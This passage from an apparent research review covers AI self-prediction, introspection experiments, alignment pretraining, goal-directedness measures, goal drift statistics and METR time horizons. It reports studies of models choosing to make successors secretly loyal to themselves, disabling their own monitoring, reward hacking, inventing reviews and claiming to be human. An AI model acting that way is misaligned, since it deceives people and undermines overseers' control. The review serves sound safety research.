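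In some tests, the models behaved so similarly that a general description of AI assistants covered nearly all of each model's behaviour. This similarity can't fully explain the poor self-predictions, which also occurred in tests where the models differed widely. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that neither pretraining nor post-training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

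Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general had one consistent effect, which was to lower the rates of harmful behaviour they predicted by about 15 percentage points. Researchers can reduce this self-flattering bias by asking the general question, but the answer will then be even weaker evidence about the individual model.

### Does writing about AI change what models do?

If models learn from text what an AI assistant is like, training them on stories about deceptive AI might make them more deceptive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four small models whose training text differed only in how much of it was about AI. Two of them received additional computer-generated documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

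The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

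| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which extended to scenarios they did not cover and persisted after post-training. When both models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the bad action in 9% of the first set of scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

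The evidence that stories about bad AI cause bad behaviour is weaker. Adding these stories raised the rate of bad behaviour by only six points in the first set and not at all in the second. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each version, so the six-point difference might be partly due to chance. The fall from 45% to 9% is much harder to explain by chance.

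But all these figures come from models choosing between two written descriptions of what an AI assistant would do, which is not the same as carrying out an action. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that their models were too small for realistic tasks with tools. The persona experiments give good reason for caution, because the models' self-descriptions changed while their behaviour mostly did not.

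There is also reason to expect some effect on behaviour. A model acts by producing text, such as a command to delete a file, and it does this with the same parameters it uses to answer questions about itself. Documents that change its predictions about what an AI assistant would say could also change which command it predicts the assistant would type.

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train larger models in the same way and let them act. They could give each model a task where it could disable its own monitoring, count how often it did so, and only then ask what it would do in that situation. If the added documents changed the models' answers but not how often they disabled the monitoring, the documents would have changed only how the models describe themselves.

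## Can a model report on itself accurately?

Models can report some facts about themselves, such as how they would complete a short sentence, better than a well-informed outsider can. But these reports are unreliable, many require special training, and the ability has seldom extended to other kinds of questions. Several results that looked like self-knowledge turned out to require only information that an outsider also had.

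### What counts as introspection

A model's self-description shows introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and is better than an outsider could produce from the same public information.

A model's description of itself needs to be grounded as well as accurate. A grounded description would change if the state it describes changed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that calls itself a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The model is right, but it may say so only because its developer trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

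Even if a model's description of itself is grounded, anyone else may be able to give the same description. Suppose a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature setting was high or low. A high temperature makes improbable words more common, so the model can infer the setting, often accurately, from how odd the sentence is. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition that would count this as introspection, because the internal state helps cause the report. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that any reader of the sentence could make the same inference. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method available to a third party that takes no more computation. In their experiments, models judged their own temperature no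 better than that of other models.

Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice in herself without observing her own behaviour, while other people would have to observe it. This matters in practice because a researcher gains nothing by asking a model about itself if an outsider can describe it just as well.

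An experiment can appear to show that a model inspects itself when the model is only judging the text it reads. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a study in which Llama 3.1 read sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The original researchers labelled each sentence according to the model's internal activity while reading it, and the model learned from examples to predict the labels of new sentences. But the aspect of the activity they chose separated wrong acts from innocent ones, so the model could predict the labels by judging the acts. Singh and colleagues used an arbitrary aspect instead. A model that could inspect itself might still have succeeded, but Llama did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

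### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For instance, they asked a model what the second character of its completion would be if it were given the text "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to make the prediction without writing out the completion first.

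GPT-4o initially predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, about as often as it would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers then trained it on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and its accuracy rose to 49.4% on sets of questions left out of the training. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, to serve as an informed outsider.

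| Behaviour to predict | Model's own accuracy | Outsider's accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | +16.7 points |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1) | +12.8 points |
| Whether hints or doubts from a user would sway Llama 3.1 | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) | -2.0 points |

Llama predicted its own short answers much more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

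Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. On this account, the model internally computes "Fuji" and then picks out the second letter. This would explain why the trained models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, since a review or a story is too long to compute in one step. The ability also has limited use because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who wants to know how a model would complete a sentence can have it do so. On the more practical question of whether a user could sway the model, Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o.

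*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises a different doubt. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models differ in many ways, not because GPT-4o lacks access to Llama's internal states. A model nearly identical to Llama would be a fairer comparison.

They made this kind of comparison with 21 open models and pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's preference between two sentences can be measured directly from the probabilities it gives them:

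preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model could access its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model. The study found no such difference, even when the second model was the same one trained from a different random starting point. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so an inability to do the task doesn't explain the result. An experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

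These models had received no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also predicted themselves badly before training, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A further experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers the objection about similarity. They took the GPT-4o that could predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to predict the new behaviour. On questions where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The old GPT-4o was very similar to the new one, so this is nearly the comparison that Song and colleagues ask for, and the result favours privileged access, although 35.4% is still a low accuracy.

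Newer work has not settled the question. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training, but that success on one task does not easily carry over to another. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

### Habits that a model learned in training

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a particular way and then asked them to describe themselves. Song and colleagues report that models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald report that models could similarly describe a habit of taking risks. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this ability as unreliable in models that have not been trained to report their habits.

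A model's description of itself can be accurate, and it depends on what the model has learned. But an outsider who had read the training examples could have given the same description, so whether the model has an advantage depends on what information the outsider has. An auditor who can't see the training data might learn something useful by asking the model, even if the developer would not.

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to have habits that were harder to guess. According to Singh and colleagues, the models learned to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, so that in choosing a flat, rent might count three times as much as size. The models then reported the weights accurately, which they could not have done from general knowledge of how people choose flats. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather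 than observing their decisions as they made them.

Learning a habit seems to be separate from learning to describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed models through training and found that they made the right decisions long before they could describe them faithfully. That ability then appeared quite suddenly. A researcher who questioned the same model just before then could have concluded that it had no self-knowledge.

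### Noticing an inserted thought

Lindsey tested whether reports depend on internal states by changing those states himself. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. The result is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning inside the model. He then added this vector to the model's activity at one layer, or stage of processing, while it answered a new prompt:

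new activity = original activity + strength × concept vector

The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly identified the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before naming the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer. None of the standard Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

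The model made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, but its true rate of false claims could still be up to about 3%. A claim to detect a thought is fairly strong evidence of an injection, because it is at least six or seven times as likely with one as without. Failing to report a thought is weak evidence that there was no injection, because the model also failed in about 80% of the trials with one. A researcher who started out thinking an injection 50% likely would still think it 44% likely after the model reported nothing. In one case, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

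Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the details of a successful report, such as how the thought felt.

#### Does the model know what the thought is?

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When a concept was injected at the best layer, 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers and 31.7% of Llama's included a claim to have detected a thought. No answer did in the few dozen trials without an injection. But at most 14% of Qwen's answers and 13% of Llama's named the right concept.

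"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama, and made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it, such as "cello" for "violin". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation and concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The correct guesses may come from the injection itself, which continues while the model writes and pushes it towards the word. When the researchers stopped injecting before the answer began, Qwen named the concept much less often.

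Lederman and Mahowald also found that an injection can make a model say "yes" too readily. Lindsey had ruled this out for unrelated questions, but they used questions that resembled the one about injected thoughts. With one setting, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than that, so the bias towards "yes" does not explain all of those claims. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

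#### What does the model detect?

Singh and colleagues argue that even the detection may be less specific than it seems. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been none.

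This shows that the models can be wrong about the source of an unusual state, but not that their reports are unrelated to the state. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal activity, so a model could correctly detect something odd and misjudge the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could make this mistake. They could not run the same test on the Claude models, but Lindsey has some evidence that those models can tell the two sources apart. He injected an unrelated concept while the models read a sentence. The models could often name the concept when he asked about their thoughts, and could still copy out the sentence when he asked for the text.

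Singh and colleagues also require an introspecting model to represent its own state, not just react to it. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeded some threshold, and it would detect many injections without representing anything about itself. Lindsey includes a similar requirement in his definition and says his evidence for it is only indirect. The requirement matters for deciding whether models are aware of their own states, but it matters less if the reports are only used as evidence, since the simple rule would also give reliable warnings.

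It is unclear how much these experiments reveal about ordinary conversations, where nothing is injected. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the parts of a model that detect injected anomalies also help it report signals that arise naturally, which suggests that the ability is not just a product of the artificial setup. But the results depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection made one Qwen model more accurate at detecting injections but reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

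*Don't Ask* (2026) studied models that rated their own states with a number. Changing the activity associated with an emotion changed the ratings in the expected direction, but the ratings were not specific to that state, and asking for them altered it. A questionnaire about a model's mood may therefore partly measure the effect of asking.

### Confidence in moral ratings

The most useful self-report for research on people would be a warning that an answer is probably wrong. Researchers could then use the ratings the model was confident in and ask people about the rest. Dillion and colleagues tested this in 2026 by asking three models how confident they were, from 1 to 7, in each of their ratings of the 144 moral scenarios.

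The table gives the correlations alongside those for the models' predictions of human confusion. A model that could detect when its rating was far from the human average would have a strongly negative correlation in the first column. The last column also includes the 60 scenarios from Schröder's study.

| Model | Confidence and the model's error | Confidence and disagreement among people | Predicted and actual confusion |
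|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -.21 | -.22 | .31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .20 | -.32 | .46 |
| GPT-5 | -.02 | -.44 | .81 |

GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to its error, and GPT-4o-mini tended to be further from people's judgements when it was more confident. But GPT-5 was the best of the three models at predicting what would confuse people, and its confidence was the most closely related to how much people disagreed.

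A model needs knowledge of people to predict what will confuse them, and its training text contains a great deal of evidence about what people find unclear. It can predict its own error only if it knows how its rating compares with theirs. Suppose people give an act an average rating of -2 and GPT-5 gives it -3.5. GPT-5 may know that the scenario is clear and that most people agree about it, but it can't tell from either fact that its rating is 1.5 points too low. If it knew that the average was -2, it could have given that rating.

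A model could learn which of its estimates are less reliable, just as a weather forecaster learns that she predicts snow less accurately than temperature by comparing her forecasts with the weather. But pretraining gives a model no comparable record of its own moral ratings alongside people's.

The question's wording might explain part of the result. Dillion and colleagues asked for the model's confidence in its own moral rating, so GPT-5 may have reported its confidence that the act was wrong, regardless of what other people thought. But for the survey on family and gender roles, they asked models to estimate the average human response and give their confidence in that estimate. Across questions and countries, GPT-4.1's confidence was still unrelated to its error (r = -.04), while Llama 3.3's error tended to be slightly lower when its confidence was higher (r = -.22).

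GPT-5's confidence helped predict how well it estimated the full spread of people's ratings. Its confidence had a correlation of -.39 with the total variation distance, so its estimates tended to be better when it was more confident. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was .28, so its confidence was misleading.

Models' errors tend to be larger on scenarios that people find confusing. A researcher may therefore get a better warning of error by asking GPT-5 how confusing people will find a scenario than by asking how sure it is of its rating. The question about confusion would not require introspection, and she could put it to a different model from the one that supplied the ratings.

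### Training on questions with known answers

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes a way to make models' self-reports more trustworthy, so that researchers can use them to investigate whether AI systems have conscious experiences or desires that matter morally. Researchers can ask people "Are you in pain?", but Perez and Long considered current models' answers to such questions spurious. They suggested training a model on many questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, while limiting incentives that would bias its reports. After this training, researchers would ask the questions whose answers they can't check.

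The main objection is that accuracy on the first kind of question may not carry over to the second. A model that learns to predict the second letter of its answers may not have learned anything that helps it report distress. Supporting this objection, Binder and colleagues found that their trained models improved on one other self-knowledge task, which resembled the training, but did not improve consistently on the rest. Singh and colleagues likewise warn that training may give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity.

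Training can also reward a model for accurate reports that aren't based on its internal state. Suppose developers train a model to say how likely it is to answer a question correctly. It could learn that it usually gets long questions about obscure topics wrong, and then give fairly accurate reports based only on the question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* calls this kind of shortcut causal bypass and finds that ordinary training on self-reports can produce it. Altering the internal state during training, so that the correct report changes with it, reduced the problem.

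Some training does carry over further. *Introspection Adapters* describes a method for training models to report a wide variety of learned behaviours. The trained models could also report behaviours quite different from those in the training, although it remains untested whether this is introspection in the strict sense. Their reports may still be enough for a developer looking for hidden behaviours, because she can check each one by testing the model.

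Nobody can check a report of pain in this way. Perez and Long suggest looking at whether a model's reports are consistent across contexts and between similar models, how confident and resilient they are, and whether the model's internal workings support them. Consistency is the weakest of these checks, because two models trained on the same text could easily give the same wrong answer. A better test of the training would hold back some checkable questions that are as unlike the training questions as possible, though questions about experience may be unlike all of them. Internal evidence can expose a false report, as it did with Claude's report of carrying the one. But researchers knew what carrying the one would look like inside a model, and they have no comparable description of pain.

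## What can a study of hours or days show about how a model's agency develops?

A study of hours or days can show that a model sometimes abandons the goal in its prompt, and that some conditions make this more likely. It can't show that the model will keep its goal for weeks, and it reveals little about how the next version will behave. Since models' reports about themselves are unreliable, the evidence has to come mainly from how the models behave.

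### Agency as a matter of degree

Agency is the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of goals and to keep pursuing them over time. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat it as something a system can have more or less of. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
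- directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if its purpose were to achieve some measurable objective
- long-term planning: it makes decisions that build on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A user with a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and write the notes, while a more agentic system does all of this once given the topic. A factory robot may work for days without an operator, but they call it autonomous without agency, because it affects only the product it is making. *The AI Agent Index*, a 2025 survey of agentic systems, links the same four characteristics to new risks.

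Agency in this sense differs from ability. Suppose one model translates a 600-page manual sentence by sentence, following a detailed style guide. A person would need weeks to do this, but the prompt supplies the goal and most of the method. Another model is told only to make a small online shop more profitable. It chooses suppliers, sets prices and writes to customers, mostly badly. The model running the shop has more agency, even though it is less able than the translating model.

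Even the shop's goal came from the prompt. None of the four characteristics requires a system to choose its own goals, and Chan and colleagues compare the arrangement to delegation, where one party sets the goal and the other decides how to reach it. Someone who asks whether a model's agency is developing may therefore be asking whether it is getting better at pursuing other people's goals or whether it has begun to pursue goals of its own. Success on longer tasks is evidence only that it is getting better at pursuing other people's goals. To look for goals nobody gave it, a researcher has to change the goal in the prompt and see which behavior stays the same. If the model buys far more computing time than it needs both when told to raise profits and when told to cut waste, neither instruction explains the purchases.

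### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure compares how well we can predict the system's behaviour when we assume it is pursuing a particular goal and when we assume it is acting at random.

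In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Assuming perfect pursuit of the cheese would predict the other 20% of its moves very badly, so the method allows for every level of competence. For each level, it takes the most random behaviour that would still get the cheese that often. It then keeps the level that best predicts the actual mouse, which here is 80%. For a single decision, the score is

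goal-directedness = average of ln(probability predicted for the actual move) − ln(1/number of possible moves)

The goal-based prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to moves towards the cheese and 0.2 to moves away from it, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = -0.50. A random prediction gives every move a probability of 0.5, so its average is ln 0.5 = -0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Scores add up over several decisions, so comparing a short run with a long one requires dividing each total by the number of decisions.

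A researcher could look for a change of goal by calculating the score separately for the early and late parts of a run. If the mouse goes from moving towards the cheese 80% of the time to 50%, the score drops from 0.19 to 0. But if it starts avoiding the cheese 80% of the time, the score stays at 0.19, because the avoidance is as predictable as the pursuit was. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this can be fixed by making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random.

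A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. A model without internet access will score 0 for the goal of copying itself to another server, whatever it would do with access. A low score may therefore reflect the test environment more than the model.

A high score is also ambiguous, because several goals can predict the same behaviour. If the cheese always lies next to a lamp, the mouse may be seeking the light, and the researcher has to move the lamp to find out. The score also doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so a model prompted to fetch cheese can score as high as a hungry mouse. MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated their method only in small experiments. A model that writes emails and code has an enormous number of possible actions, so in practice a researcher would have to reduce its behaviour to a few choices, such as whether it buys from the cheaper of two suppliers.

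### Where a change can happen

A model's behaviour can change within one run, from one session to the next, or through training.

| Timescale | What changes | What a study of hours or days can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Within one run | The context, which is the prompt plus everything the model has since written and received | The change itself, up to the length of the run |
| Across sessions | Notes or other stored memory that software adds to later prompts | The change itself, if the study includes several sessions |
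| Across training and model versions | The parameters | Differences between saved versions, but seldom the whole process that produced them |

A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run, but its behaviour can still change a great deal because every word it writes depends on the context. Suppose the model running the shop has an instruction to buy from the cheapest supplier. Six hours later, its context contains that instruction and 300 emails from a supplier who keeps stressing quality. If the model starts paying more for quality, the emails are the likely cause, and a fresh run without them should begin as the first one did. Such a change resembles a person giving in to sales pressure more than a person maturing.

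Stored notes can carry such a change into later sessions. If the model writes "quality matters more than price" in its notes, every later session will start with that line, even though its parameters haven't changed. A researcher can test this in minutes by starting one session with the notes and another without them.

Changing a model's parameters affects every new run, whatever the context. Training a leading model takes much longer than a few days, but a researcher can compare saved copies from different stages of training in an afternoon.

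Developmental psychologists face a similar choice between testing several age groups once, in a cross-sectional study, and following the same people over time, in a longitudinal one. Suppose 70-year-olds do worse than 20-year-olds on a test of reasoning. They may have declined with age, or had less schooling when they were young. Testing the same people at 20 and at 70 would remove the difference in schooling, but it would take fifty years. Some participants would drop out, and others might improve because they had seen the test before.

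A comparison of successive commercial models is cross-sectional. The models may differ in size, training text and post-training all at once, so a difference in their behaviour doesn't show how any one model developed. Testing saved copies from a single training run is longitudinal, and it is easier with models than with people. A test leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model can't improve through practice, and the researcher can go back to an earlier copy. She needs enough copies to see how quickly an ability develops. In the study that followed models' introspection through training, the ability to describe their own decisions appeared quite suddenly, which two widely spaced tests would not have shown.

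Researchers can also save the context of a run after six hours and continue from that point many times, changing one thing each time, which psychologists cannot do with a person. They can then use short experiments to study conditions that arise only late in a long run, provided that somebody has done the long run. An invented history of 100 hours would be easier to produce, but the model might behave differently after it than after a history produced by its own actions.

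### What a short study can establish

One clear case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. If the model running the shop invents a customer review once in 200 runs, it is capable of doing so, and a longer study cannot overturn that finding unless the researchers misread what happened.

A short study can also show that a behaviour is more likely under one condition than under another. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 runs to include the persistent supplier's emails and 100 to leave them out. The model abandons the cheapest-supplier rule in 30 of the runs with the emails and 10 of those without. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 31, so the emails very probably make this model more likely to abandon the rule in this task.

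Neither result shows that the behaviour persists. The model might follow the rule again the next morning, when it starts with an empty context. A short upward trend also doesn't show that the behaviour will keep increasing. If the share of runs in which the model breaks the rule rises from 10% to 20% to 30% over three hours, the share could keep rising or stay at 30%.

Absence is even harder to establish, because a longer run gives the model more chances to change course and may expose it to conditions that don't arise in the first hour.

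### Sixty hours without goal drift

Goal drift is a change over a run in the goal that a model's actions serve, without an instruction to change it. Suppose researchers run a model 60 times for an hour each and observe no drift. If drift occurs at a constant rate of λ events per hour, the probability of observing none in H hours is

P(no drift) = e^(−λH)

The 95% upper bound is the event rate λ at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events in 60 hours. Setting e^(−60λ) equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/60, or 0.05 events per hour. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/H after H hours with no events.

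A rate of 0.05 sounds low, but the risk accumulates over a long run.

| Length of run | Chance of drift at the upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% |
| 10 hours | 39% |
| 24 hours | 70% |
| 100 hours | 99% |

The study is therefore good evidence that the model seldom drifts in the first hour, but it is compatible both with the model never drifting and with drift being almost certain over 100 hours. To bring the upper bound on the probability of drift in a 100-hour run down to 5%, the researchers would need about 5,800 hours without drift.

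Even the bound of 0.05 is too low if the researchers overlook some cases. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.10.

The choice of tasks matters too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example about success rather than drift. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If drift depends entirely on the task, and the 60 runs consist of six tasks repeated ten times each, the researchers have only six independent observations. Up to 39% of similar tasks could then still cause drift within the first hour.

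### Why a constant rate is an assumption

If the rate is constant, hour 90 is no riskier than hour 1, and 5,800 one-hour runs are as informative as 58 runs of 100 hours. But a one-hour run contains no direct evidence about hour 90, which the researchers have assumed is like hour 1.

In general, the chance of drift over a run depends on the rates in all its hours:

P(drift) = 1 − e^(−sum of the hourly rates)

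The table shows three ways the rate could change. In each case, the average rate in the first hour is 0.0005.

| Later rate | Chance that 60 one-hour runs show no drift | Chance of drift in a 100-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every hour | 97% | 0.1% |
| Stays constant | 97% | 5% |
| Rises steadily from zero, by 0.001 per hour | 97% | 99% |

The study would almost certainly give the same clean result in all three cases, although the risk over 100 hours ranges from negligible to nearly certain.

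All three patterns are plausible. The rate could fall if drift mostly comes from misreading the instructions, since such mistakes tend to show early. It could stay constant if the cause arrives at random, such as a manipulative email. It could rise as the original instruction becomes a smaller part of the context. The rate could also be zero until a particular event, such as the software first summarising old text to make room for more. If that happens after ten hours, one-hour runs will never reveal the problem, so only longer runs can show which pattern holds.

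Hours may also be the wrong unit. If drift depends on how much text a model has processed or how many actions it has taken, a model that works twice as fast will drift just as far in half the time. Researchers should report the number of actions and the amount of text along with the hours.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's measurements can easily give the impression that models already pursue goals for days. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has the model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve of this form:

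P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, and METR warns against reading it as the time a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If a model is five times as fast, it finishes a 40-hour week of human work in eight hours. A horizon of a week would then be evidence that the model can stay on task for eight hours.

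To locate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set it introduced in January 2026 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. She reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that it was difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability because it had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

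METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The 16-hour notice therefore reflected a limit of the older tasks, not of the models. The models did worse where success was harder to define. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

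Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. METR (2026) also estimated in March that correcting errors in the human completion times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

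The time a task takes humans isn't an even scale of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

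Results from inside AI companies are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, 1/33 of the length projected from METR's data. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because METR's times come from people new to the task, and a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time.

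For questions about agency, the content of the tasks matters more than these uncertainties. METR designed the older tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, so the prompt supplies the goal. Lee points out that in real projects the goals may change as people work. The older tasks also seldom penalize mistakes and involve no other agents, as METR acknowledges in a passage that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A model could therefore complete all of them without dealing with anyone who wanted it to do something else.

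Success and failure also reveal little about what a model was pursuing. A model may pursue the intended goal throughout and still fail because the task is too hard. It may also pass without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR checks for this and corrects the scores, but each attempt still enters the horizon calculation only as a success or a failure. A researcher interested in agency would want to know how often the model aimed at the score instead of the task, and whether it did so more often as the run went on.

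The researcher might also choose different tasks, and 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems would be a useful test of goal drift if one model solved them in sequence, with the earlier work still in its context. METR doesn't count such a set as a 1,000-hour task, because many copies of a model could solve the problems in parallel. With a single model, the researcher could compare its work on the first hundred problems and the last hundred to see whether it was still trying to solve them.

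## What have longer runs and studies of training found?

In longer runs, models have dropped the goals they were given, ruined businesses that had been doing well and claimed to be human. None of the studies shows a model developing a lasting goal of its own. Most of the changes depended on the context, and several ended when it changed. Training can make longer-lasting changes to the values a model expresses, sometimes within the first tenth of a training stage.

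In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a long-running model because of how the model had behaved.

### Three readings of the same behaviour

Suppose a model is told to run a shop at a profit, and after a week it starts giving the stock away. There are several possible explanations, and they predict different things. The model may now be pursuing a different goal, such as pleasing customers. It may have lost track of a long context and stopped accounting for what the stock cost. Or it may have taken on a role from its training text, such as the kindly shopkeeper in a children's story.

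| Reading | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| A changed goal | The model works competently towards the new end, even in unfamiliar situations | Remind it of the original goal and see whether it carries on |
| Losing track | The model makes mistakes in many directions, and more of them as the context grows | Supply the missing facts or shorten the context |
| A role from training text | The model's behaviour and style fit a familiar kind of character | Change whatever suggests the role, such as a prompt that calls the model an "owner" |

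The readings can also combine, because a mistake may create a situation that suggests a role.

### Competing goals in a trading simulation

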